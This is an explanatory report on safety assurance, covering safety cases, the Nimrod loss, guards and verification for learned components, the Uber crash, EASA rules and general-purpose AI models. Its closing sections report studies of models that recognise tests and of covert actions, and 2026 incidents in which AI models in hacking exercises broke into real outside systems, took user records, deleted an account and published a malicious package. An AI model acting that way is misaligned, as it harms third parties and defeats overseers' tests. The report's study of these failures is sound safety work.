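A separate team can also write a *countercase*, which argues that the pump *can* give an overdose. The team needs only one strong objection to succeed. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes a similar practice, in which the software company asks its engineers to record every doubt and to argue that the system is unsafe. The company is enthusiastic about the results, though this is its own account. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies objections from published safety cases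 and could give such teams a starting list, but this use is still untested.

The difficulty with indefeasibility is knowing when to stop looking for objections. A case may have no unanswered objections because the system is safe or because its authors stopped looking too soon. Bloomfield and Rushby's best answer is that authors should record the objections they considered, so that a reviewer can see how thoroughly they searched.

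### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The cause was fuel leaking onto a hot pipe, not software. A safety case completed the year before had declared the aircraft safe.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official investigation, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalls that 40 per cent of the risks in the safety case had not been closed off or properly mitigated, including the fatal one. The case did not address the lack of fire suppression where the fire started. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write it, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

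The review also found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave believes that military safety cases tended to argue that an aircraft was safe when they should have examined what might make it unsafe.

This tendency to look for support, known as *confirmation bias*, also occurs outside the military. In *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias*, 42 graduate students designed tests for a program from its written requirements. They wrote significantly more tests to check that the program did what the requirements described than tests that might show it going wrong. Designing tests as a student differs from writing safety cases as an engineer, but the temptation to look for support is probably stronger for engineers whose employer wants to sell the product.

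The loss of the Nimrod is better evidence against careless safety cases than against safety cases as such. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He still called safety cases "invaluable", but recommended making them shorter, giving front-line staff a major role in writing them, and renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

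The Nimrod safety case would have failed Bloomfield and Rushby's criterion because it left so many known risks unresolved. But somebody would have had to apply the criterion, and the people involved were already convinced the aircraft was safe.

### Putting a number on an argument

Under Assurance 2.0, if the lower claims in a case together guarantee the top claim, a buyer can calculate their confidence in the top claim from their confidence in the lower ones. If the lower claims are independent of each other, the buyer multiplies the confidence in each. With 95 per cent confidence in each of the pump's four claims, the result is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. If the claims may not be independent, the buyer can add the four 5 per cent doubts instead. The total doubt is then at most 20 per cent, so the confidence is at least 80 per cent.

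If a case rests on 20 claims, each held with 95 per cent confidence, multiplying the confidence levels gives only 36 per cent for the whole case. Adding up the doubts gives 100 per cent, so that method guarantees no minimum level of confidence. A manufacturer that wrote out 20 assumptions could therefore look worse than one that listed four and forgot the rest.

Researchers have proposed more elaborate methods. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 and, for nine of them, found examples in which the method gave implausible results. They had no suitable worked example to start from for the other three, so the study did not show that those methods give plausible results.

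One common problem was that the calculation could hide missing or contrary evidence. Suppose an assessor scores how well a design deals with each of 21 hazards, from 1 (very badly) to 5 (very well). If 20 hazards score 5 and the last scores 1, the average is 4.8, which looks excellent even if the last hazard is a serious one, such as fire.

Only two of the 12 methods came with any empirical support. For one of them, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to rate the strength of short arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student rated the same argument twice, the two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point, depending on the type of argument. The method's ratings differed from the students' by about as much. But the researchers had used the students' ratings to set up the method, and agreement between the two does not show that either is right.

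Supporters of the other method surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Graydon and Holloway point out that people sometimes give the answers they think researchers want, and that nobody had shown that the experts could judge the method's accuracy.

A number can still be useful for finding the weakest claim in a case. It is poor grounds for declaring a pump safe.

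### Arguments and prescriptive standards

The alternative to an argument is a standard that specifies what developers must do. The aviation standard DO-178C, for example, sets objectives for planning, reviewing and testing software. Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives at Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. He points out that if Level A provides convincing assurance, the lower levels must provide less, and that the industry needs some measure of how much less.

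NASA's *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* says that guidelines of this kind essentially specify only the evidence developers must produce, and that the main new element in an assurance case is its explicit argument. The pump's manufacturer could therefore follow such a standard without ever explaining why a patient was safe, and a team could follow the 44 trust principles without giving a similar explanation.

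The 2007 committee thought an argument would usually provide much stronger assurance. It cited a study in which testers could meet the demanding coverage requirement for the most critical aviation software and still miss a class of bugs that automatic code analysis finds easily. A developer who has to justify the evidence can choose the analysis instead.

Britain began requiring safety cases for similar reasons. Graydon and Holloway trace the approach to a 1970s government committee, which found that detailed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Thirty years later, the Nimrod review found that people had also complied without thinking when they wrote a safety case.

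Companies may also find an argument easier to slant in their favour than a list of rules. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson reads Leveson as suggesting that companies prefer safety cases for commercial reasons. He replies that the requirements were not cheap or easy to meet, and that they made companies take much more responsibility for managing risk.

DO-178C's major advantage is its good record in airline service, which Daniels and Tudor described. The record does not show which of the standard's 71 objectives contributed to it, but assurance cases have no comparable record. Replacing the standard with an argument alone would be rash for familiar kinds of aircraft software. For a new kind of machine, a standard may have no relevant record, and then an argument is needed to explain why the evidence is enough.

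Developers can also do both. The pump's manufacturer could follow a standard to produce the evidence, then write a short argument connecting that evidence to the patient.

### Who checks the case

An assessor's approval justifies more trust if the assessor would have refused a bad case. Suppose manufacturers submit 100 pump designs, of which ten are unsafe. A lenient assessor approves all 90 safe designs and eight of the unsafe ones, so about 8 per cent of the approved designs are unsafe, only slightly less than the original 10 per cent. A strict assessor approves the 90 safe designs and one unsafe one, which reduces the proportion to about 1 per cent.

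A manufacturer that chooses and pays its own assessor has a reason to prefer a lenient one. The 2007 committee therefore advised customers who cannot check a case themselves to use a third party whose judgement is free of commercial pressure from the supplier.

Besides independence, an assessor needs enough knowledge to notice what is missing, and enough time and authority to refuse approval. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* notes, but it was still signed off. Haddon-Cave complains that audits of military safety cases tended to look at process rather than substance, so an auditor could confirm that people had attended the required meetings without asking about the hot pipe.

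He wants insiders to write safety cases, and Jackson wants outsiders to check them. These proposals are compatible because each addresses a different weakness. A nurse who has used the pump for years is more likely than a consultant to think of a kinked tube, and someone with nothing to gain from the sale is more likely to insist that the manufacturer fix the problem.

### Evidence that assurance cases work

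In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) say the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. They work at the University of York, where much of the early research on safety cases took place, so they have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) describe 12 uses of assurance cases in a range of fields, and a 2017 study examined how effective such cases are. Habli and colleagues treat the 2017 study as the main work on the question, but it relied on interviews in which people reported on their own practice and on published literature, which contained very little systematic empirical work. Habli and colleagues regard reports from large, successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes, since nobody knows how those projects would have gone without a safety case.

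Habli and colleagues note that few safety methods of any kind have better evidence than safety cases, and they do not conclude that safety cases are useless. Companies rarely publish their cases or share data, and controlled studies are expensive. Habli and colleagues think it is pointless to ask whether safety cases have any effect, because they at least cost money that a company could have spent on something else. They want researchers to compare safety cases with rival approaches and find out how each changes what engineers do.

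Serious accidents are rare, so counting them would take too long to show whether writing an assurance case helps. Researchers could instead plant ten flaws in the design of a pump, including a limiter that restarts its count on the hour, and give the design to 40 teams of working engineers. Half the teams, chosen at random, would write an assurance case. The others would spend the same number of hours reviewing and testing the design under a prescriptive standard. If the teams writing a case found clearly more of the flaws, especially the dangerous ones, that would be good evidence that writing the argument helps.

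A second experiment could test the assessors who read the cases, by giving them cases for designs with and without serious flaws and asking which they would approve. If they approved the flawed designs almost as often as the others, an approved case would give a hospital little reason to trust a pump, however much the manufacturer had learned from writing the case.

The planted flaws should come from real accidents where possible. Researchers can invent only flaws that they can think of, and the Nimrod safety case was wrong about a danger that looks obvious now.

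## Learned components: restricting them or assuring them directly

The limiter in the infusion pump had to allow at most 95 turns in any 60 minutes. Proofs, tests and assurance cases all start from a precise requirement like that. Nobody can write one for the part of a driverless car that recognises pedestrians. A pedestrian may be a toddler, a man in a wheelchair or somebody carrying a mattress, and the car receives only a grid of coloured dots. Developers therefore train a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, on labelled pictures until most of its answers are right. They hope it will also be right about similar pictures, but they have no written definition of which pictures count as similar.

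*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides traditional safety engineering into eight steps and traces the difficulty of assuring learned components mainly to two of them: specifying how the system works and verifying that it meets its safety requirements. Daniels and Tudor observed that verification has an excellent record in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute modern accidents to an earlier step, checking whether the requirements deal with every hazard. A learned component therefore undermines verification, the most successful step, while checking the requirements, the weakest step, remains as hard as before.

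### Two perspectives

In their 2024 report on AI, Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two ways to handle a learned component. Under what they call the *dependability perspective*, engineers place no trust in the component. They surround it with guards, conventional components that check its behaviour during operation, and the safety argument depends only on parts that people understand almost completely. Under the *trustworthiness perspective*, engineers claim some assurance for the learned component itself, based on how they trained, tested or analysed it.

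Elsewhere, both words name properties of a system, but here they name strategies for obtaining those properties. A car with good guards could be trustworthy in Parnas's sense, and Avižienis and colleagues could call a car dependable whichever strategy its makers followed.

Bloomfield and Rushby regard the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, with a design's place on it set by how much its safety argument relies on the learned parts. They favour the dependability end, and in 2024 they did not think anyone could assure learned behaviour directly in most applications. They were thinking mainly of machines that can kill people, and they accept that many other uses of AI need much less assurance.

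### A guard for a drone

A clear example of a guard is one for a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. A neural network can fly the drone in any way within that block, while a conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position. If the drone is about to leave the block, a conventional guidance system takes over.

If the drone flies at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 4 metres per second every second, it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. Half a second's delay adds 10 metres, and a possible error in its position adds another 5. The guard therefore has to take control when the drone is 65 metres from the boundary. Engineers can specify this rule exactly and prove that the code follows it, without knowing anything about the network.

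The method works because a few outside measurements are enough to tell whether the drone is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to monitoring an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate. Operators likewise judge the state of a reactor core from a few measurements, such as pressure and flow, without modelling everything inside it.

A guard also adds complexity and may introduce new hazards. A guard that stops a drone by cutting its motors could drop it on a crowd, and one that relies on satellite navigation might fail if somebody jams the signal.

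### The two-channel result

Littlewood and Rushby worked out in 2012 how much protection a simple second system can provide. Let p be the probability that the network would take the drone out of its airspace on a given flight, and r the probability that the guard has a fault. A fault-free guard stops every attempt. If the guard is faulty, assume the worst, which is that it fails on exactly the flights where the network does. Then

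probability of an escape ≤ r × p

Suppose the network alone would fly the aircraft out of the airspace once in 1,000 flights, and an assessor is 99 per cent confident that the guard is fault-free. The probability that the aircraft leaves the airspace is then at most 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000 per flight.

The multiplication is valid because r describes whether the guard has a fault, not how often it fails. Any fault is present before take-off, so a difficult flight cannot make one more likely. The assessor must still check that the two estimates don't depend on the same mistake, such as a wrong map of the airspace.

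Over 10,000 flights, there is a 99 per cent chance that the guard is sound and no drone escapes, and a 1 per cent chance that it is faulty and up to about ten do. The result therefore doesn't mean that one flight in every 100,000 will end in an escape. The calculation leaves out the harm a guard could do by intervening when it shouldn't.

An assessor can be 99 per cent confident that this guard is fault-free because it is small and has a complete specification. It is hard to say what "fault-free" would mean for a neural network that recognises pedestrians.

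### When the guard has to see

A driverless car needs a guard that accounts for other people on the road. The car's perception system builds a model of its surroundings, which other software uses to choose what to do. A conventional guard can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit anything in that model. But if the perception system has missed a pedestrian, the model won't include her, and the guard will allow a manoeuvre that would hit her.

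Engineers could give the guard its own, simpler sensors, like those in the automatic emergency brakes of ordinary cars. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt this is enough. They cite American Automobile Association tests in which such brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but ineffective against side collisions at junctions. One study needed 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents by human drivers. Some hazards involve no collision, as when robotaxis in San Francisco got in the way of emergency services.

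They also consider the more hopeful view that a guard might need to recognise only when a car must brake or swerve. There may be countless ways to get into danger, but in the last second the car can do little else. Somebody would still have to show that the guard always chooses correctly.

The alternative is to use AI in the guard, which could detect hazards earlier and respond more gently. But then the guard needs assurance for the same reason the car did. Sometimes it is better to change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an automated shuttle bus on its own track, where it would not need sophisticated perception to avoid other traffic.

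### Why two learned systems may fail together

Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the failure rates of two separately trained perception systems to estimate how often both will fail. If each system misses one pedestrian in 10,000, that calculation would give a rate of one in 100 million for both missing the same pedestrian.

Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 is hard to recognise, perhaps because of fog or an unusual posture. Each system misses a tenth of the hard cases and none of the others, so each has a failure rate of one in 10,000. Even if chance alone decides which hard cases each system misses, they will miss the same pedestrian with probability

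0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

That is once in 100,000, a thousand times more often than the multiplication gave. The second system adds nothing if both systems miss the same hard cases because neither was trained on pictures like them.

In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a driverless Cruise car, which dragged her several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby wonder whether any training set would have included such a scene. They add that such rare cases do not seem to run out as developers collect more of them.

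Combining different perception systems usually improves reliability, but nobody can predict by how much, just as nobody can for separately written conventional programs. Two neural networks may have even more in common than two such programs if their developers trained them on the same images.

### Three layers in a nuclear plant

A second learned system can still be useful if the safety argument doesn't depend on it. Nuclear plants offer a model with three layers of protection. The control system runs the plant efficiently and safely. If the plant drifts towards the edge of its normal range, a limitation system brings it back. If that fails, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest safety target, but the limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

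Bloomfield and Rushby propose that a car have a learned driving system, a second learned system that handles only safety, and a conventional emergency brake. If the first system mistakes a solid object for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the emergency brake would detect an obstruction and stop the car violently. But the second system, which doesn't identify objects, might change lanes before that happens.

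The table compares several arrangements that they consider.

| Protection for the learned driving system | Strong assurance? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Safety depends entirely on learned parts |
| A check on planned actions that uses the car's own picture of the road | No | The check cannot allow for a pedestrian whom perception has missed |
| An emergency brake with conventional sensors | Yes, for the hazards it can detect | Abrupt stops and false alarms |
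| The brake and the check, with two perception systems contributing to the picture | Yes, for the hazards the brake can detect | Nobody knows how much the extra perception system helps |
| The brake, the check, two perception systems, and extra conventional guards for particular conditions | Yes, for the hazards the guards can detect | The car must recognise which conditions it is in |

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the last arrangement. It builds on the idea of an *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to operate. For example, a company might let its car drive itself only on motorways, where there are few pedestrians, and require it to hand over control elsewhere. Bloomfield and Rushby would divide such domains into much narrower ones, each with its own guard. Radar with emergency braking may work well in slow traffic, while on an open road a camera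 with a longer range could trigger gradual slowing.

A detector then has to identify which conditions the car is in, and it also needs assurance. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task is simple enough that it might not need AI.

Combining several perception systems into one picture also creates problems. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the car should continually predict what its sensors will show next and treat a large error as a warning. If a vehicle ahead vanishes, for example, the car could infer that another vehicle is hiding it and change lanes as a precaution. But a system that cannot see white trucks against clouds would predict that none are there, and its sensors would appear to confirm the prediction, so the car could hit one without warning.

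### Specifying part of the behaviour

To assure the component itself, engineers need a specification to check it against. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, a research roadmap by Abeywickrama and colleagues (2022), says that specifying the behaviour of autonomous systems "remains more a craft than it being a science". One approach is a *partial specification*, which states some conditions that correct behaviour must meet without defining it completely.

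Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but an engineer can require that

- slightly darkening a picture does not make a pedestrian disappear from the output
- an object does not turn from a person into a lorry and back within a second
- the system never reports a pedestrian ten metres tall
- the system detects at least 999 in 1,000 pedestrians within 50 metres, in a stated range of weather and light.

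Testing the first three requirements can expose mistakes without anyone labelling the pictures. But a system that never detected anybody would meet all three, so the fourth is still needed. Testing the fourth means comparing the system's answers with human labels, and the result depends on which pictures the testers use.

### Requirements on the data

Training images partly serve as a specification, so developers also need requirements for them. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that Hawkins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, devotes one of its six stages to data.

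1. Define what the learned component does within the whole system and which hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component, such as the distance at which it must detect a pedestrian.
3. Set requirements for the data and show that the data meet them.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made along the way.
5. Verify the model with data that the developers did not use in training.
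6. Install the model in the system, test it there, and plan how to monitor it.

Each of the six AMLAS stages produces part of an assurance case. The data have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a car that will drive in Norway, a million pictures of sunny streets in Arizona would not be relevant, and perhaps not complete either. AMLAS gives developers an organised set of questions, but a developer could complete every stage with weak answers.

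Accuracy is hard to achieve. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that training sets are so large that developers often have another AI system label the pictures. The two researchers do not accept such labels as high-quality data. If the labeling system misses people in wheelchairs, the new system may learn to miss them too, and a test with labels from the same source would count those misses as correct.

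Completeness is hard to show because conditions can combine in so many ways. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that verification leaves no safety gaps in the operational design domain. EASA's guidance suggests dividing the range of conditions into small boxes and checking how much data each one contains. If engineers divide each of ten conditions, such as light, rain, speed and distance, into ten ranges, there are 10¹⁰ boxes. A million pictures would leave at least 99.99% of them empty. Some combinations are impossible, and engineers can merge others, but each merger assumes that the network will behave similarly throughout the larger box.

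### Hazards without a malfunction

A car can injure someone even when every part works as its designers intended. For example, low sun might make a cyclist too faint for the car's neural network to detect, even though the camera has no fault. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), the standard covers hazards from functional insufficiencies and gaps in specifications, and emphasises defining the operational design domain, detecting when the vehicle has left it, and then switching to a safe fallback.

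The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers reduce the known hazards by improving the design, and search for unknown ones through analysis and driving trials. They cannot list the hazards that remain unknown, but they can estimate how often they will meet new ones.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the share of future observations that will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a car's trial produces 2,000 hazardous scenes, and 100 of them are the only example of their kind, about 5 per cent of future hazardous scenes should be of a kind that did not appear in the trial. This assumes that future driving resembles the trial and that people agree on what counts as a new kind. If the percentage stays the same after another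 year of trials, the engineers have good reason not to release the car yet.

### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function, so people can prove things about it. Suppose one unit in a network receives two numbers, x and y, and outputs 2x − y, or zero if that is negative. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must lie between

2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1

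This covers infinitely many inputs with two calculations. A tool can repeat the process layer by layer and may be able to show that the final score for "pedestrian" stays above the score for "no pedestrian" for any change to the picture within a small range.

The simple version often fails on large networks because it treats every unit as reaching its extreme value at the same time, so the ranges grow too wide to prove anything. Exact methods avoid this by handling the cases where a unit outputs zero separately from those where it doesn't. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, though good tools can rule out most of them without checking each one.

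In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved properties of neural networks with 300 units each, built for an experimental system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. One property was that a network's score for the "clear of conflict" advice always stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. By 2022, a competition for verification tools included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though some of the checks covered changes to only a few pixels.

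The small networks had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so engineers could describe dangerous situations directly. For the image classifier, they could only describe small changes to particular pictures. A proof about such changes might establish that a network that doesn't recognise a woman pushing a bicycle also fails to recognise her in slightly dimmer light.

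In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that engineers had achieved guarantees of this kind only for relatively simple systems, not for systems such as the object detector of a driverless car. Even where such guarantees were possible, they thought engineers were proving the wrong property, because a car's perception must be accurate, not just unaffected by small changes in its input. They compared most such proofs to automatic checks for particular coding mistakes, which are useful but don't show that a program does its job.

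### EASA's proposal for aviation

EASA has to decide how much of this evidence is enough for aircraft. Its paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026), acknowledges that breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as developers do for conventional systems, may not fully describe learned behaviour. The UK CAA has a similar problem. Its consultation document, *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, describes the existing certification specifications for small aeroplanes as inadequate for machine learning.

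On 10 November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. Its sense of "trustworthiness" is closer to the long lists of qualities than to Bloomfield and Rushby's usage, since it includes human oversight and ethics as well as technical assurance.

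The technical part depends heavily on *learning assurance*, which *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) describes as EASA's equivalent of development assurance for conventional software. According to EASA, as quoted in Halldale's trade-press article *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal would require developers to define an operational domain for each system and show that the training, validation and test data represent it accurately. They would also have to monitor the system in service and follow a controlled, documented process for any update. The system could not keep learning during operation.

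These are mostly methods for assuring the component, but EASA also intends to limit, at least initially, how critical a function an AI system may perform. The rules therefore belong somewhere in the middle of Bloomfield and Rushby's spectrum. Developers could take some credit for training and testing, but not enough to let a neural network perform an aircraft's most critical functions.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI should meet the same standards as any other aviation system and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use. If this means someone must be able to trace how the system reached each decision, it would rule out most neural networks, however well they performed. EASA instead wants a level of explanation that suits the use.

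*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives developers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about an aircraft's operation into evidence about a neural network. For example, one engineer might interpret "approaches in poor visibility" as requiring a thousand foggy images and another as requiring a hundred thousand, and the framework may not specify how many are enough.

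The proposal is not yet law. The aviation journalist Matt Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them as of September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of further guidance on advanced automation, including operations with no human user present, and asked for comments by 12 August.

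### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber driverless test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her several seconds earlier. The table gives the classifications that Bloomfield and Rushby take from the accident report, with approximate distances for a car travelling at a steady 40 miles per hour.

| Seconds before impact | Distance | Sensor | Classification |
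|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 100 m | Radar | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | 93 m | Lidar (laser ranging) | Other |
| 4.2 | 75 m | Lidar | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 68 to 48 m | Lidar | Alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | 46 m | Lidar | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | 27 m | Lidar | Unknown |
| 1.2 | 21 m | Lidar | Bicycle |

The car combined its sensor data by giving priority first to one sensor and then to another. Because the classification kept changing, the software never detected that she was moving into the car's path.

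To restrict the learned system, an engineer would add a guard that ignored the classification and braked for any solid object about to be in the car's way. At 40 miles per hour, with a half-second delay and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 32 metres to stop, so the guard would have had to act at least 1.8 seconds before impact. If it had acted 2.6 seconds before, the car would have stopped with about 14 metres to spare, but at 1.5 seconds it would still have hit her at about 19 miles per hour.

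The guard would have difficulty determining that she was about to enter the car's path. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have been about 2.5 metres to one side of the point of impact when the guard had to act. A guard that braked for everyone that close to the car's path would often stop for people standing on the pavement. A better guard would track the object's position and detect that it was moving steadily towards the car's lane, without having to determine whether it was a bicycle.

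Uber's modified Volvo came with an emergency-braking system, which Uber disabled when its own software was driving. A human operator was supposed to take over in an emergency but was not watching the road. The case illustrates why EASA's conference paper warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

An engineer assuring the component itself could have caught the problem with a partial specification requiring that an object not keep changing type. The component would have repeatedly failed this requirement on recordings of similar scenes, even without labels. Under AMLAS or EASA's proposal, a reviewer could also have asked whether the test data included people walking bicycles across the road at night, away from a marked crossing.

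Before the crash, though, a reviewer would have had to think of these conditions among many thousands of combinations. Proofs of robustness might not have helped either, because each classification could have been stable under small changes to the sensor data while the sequence as a whole made no sense. Bloomfield and Rushby note that companies have since adopted better ways of combining sensors, but in 2024 knew of no way to provide assurance for these methods.

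In this case the guard seems the better protection, because its designers would have needed to foresee only that something solid might cross the road, not that it would be a woman with a bicycle. Direct assurance would also have been valuable, since a perception system that recognised her at 100 metres could have slowed the car gently, long before any emergency.

### Evidence for moving along the spectrum

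The two-channel result gives a rough idea of how much evidence a guard can replace. To show that driverless cars are ten times safer than human drivers, a company needs about 2.5 billion miles without a death. Suppose it adds an emergency guard and is 99 per cent confident that the guard would prevent every fatal crash the learned system might otherwise cause. The learned system must then average less than one potentially fatal mistake in about 8 million miles. The company could support that claim with 25 million miles without such a mistake, which Waymo's fleet covers in about six weeks.

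The result depends heavily on which mistakes the guard can detect. If a fifth of potentially fatal mistakes are ones the guard is not designed to catch, such as pulling out in front of a car coming from the side, the requirement rises to about 520 million miles. Engineers might therefore gain more by extending the guard to cover junctions than by further reducing the chance that it contains a fault.

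A guard can also give the company evidence about the learned system, because each intervention marks a possible mistake that might otherwise go unnoticed. Interventions are far more common than deaths, so the company can measure their rate within weeks. If they were about as rare in a new city as the company had predicted before driving there, it would have good reason to trust the learned system more. But a guard that relied on the same perception as the learned system would miss the same pedestrians, so the company would need separate recordings to find out how often the two failed together.

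Claims as strong as those for aircraft would need some understanding of why the network gives the answers it does. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby saw progress in linking groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but thought it was still some way short of what assurance needs. In a demanding test, engineers would examine a pedestrian detector's weights and predict which kinds of people it will miss. Another team could then run the detector on photographs of thousands of people, including some of those kinds. If it missed the kinds of people the engineers had predicted and almost nobody else, a regulator would have much better grounds for relying on it than after another million successful detections.

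## General-purpose AI models and agents

Unlike a pedestrian detector, which does one task, a general-purpose AI model may write a poem, check a contract and repair a program within a minute. An *agent*, which is such a model with tools for acting on a computer, may work all day on a task described in two sentences. The developer of a general-purpose model or agent cannot list the conditions under which people will use it, so there is no operational design domain to test it against.

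### A component without a stated use

Safety engineers normally begin by describing a system's environment, setting requirements and looking for hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby think the developer of a general-purpose model can hardly do any of this, because it does not know what others will build with it. They point out that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own, since software can cause harm only as part of a larger system. They would leave these early steps to whoever builds the application, and ask the model's developer which general claims would help those builders most.

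A failure rate measured across all of a model's users may mean little for any one of them. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 100,000 ordinary requests, but to one in 100 questions about mixing medicines. If one request in 1,000 is about medicines, the overall rate is

0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00002

or two in 100,000. A pharmacy chain that uses the same model to answer its customers' questions would get a rate 500 times higher.

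The evidence a user needs also depends on what happens to the model's output. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two uses of the same AI-written code. A programmer who reads the code before accepting it mainly needs it to be correct and to fit the rest of the program, and can catch problems while reading. If an agent installs the code without review, the user also needs to know how bad a mistake could be, because people might not notice it until the program fails.

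### Systems that recognise a test

Current AI models can often tell a test from real use, whereas the reactor shutdown program in the earlier calculations could not tell a test from an emergency. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.83 means that, given one example of each kind, the model would rate the real test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time.

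This *evaluation awareness* matters if it changes what a model does. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its users or developers. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

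A model can also behave *worse* when it classifies a situation as not real. Suppose two models each recognise 90 per cent of tests and mistake 1 per cent of real situations for tests.

| | Harm when it assumes a test | Harm when it assumes reality | Harm that testers see | Harm in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 5% | 0.5% | 4.95% |
| Model B | 50% | 0% | 45% | 0.5% |

Testers would find model A 90 times safer than model B, but model A would be about ten times more dangerous in real use. More tests would only measure the misleading figures more precisely. To correct the figures, the testers would have to know what each model assumed about its situation.

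### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it described three similar incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and in September it described a fourth.

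All four happened during "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The instructions also did not state which computers the models were allowed to attack.

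| Claude model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable by accident, tried eight times to give up, then broke into an outsider's computer | It used up its budget |
| Opus 4.7 | Found a real company with nearly the same name as its target, downloaded user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down, searched nearby addresses and broke into a real system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
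| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry of Python software | Time ran out while it was preparing another package |

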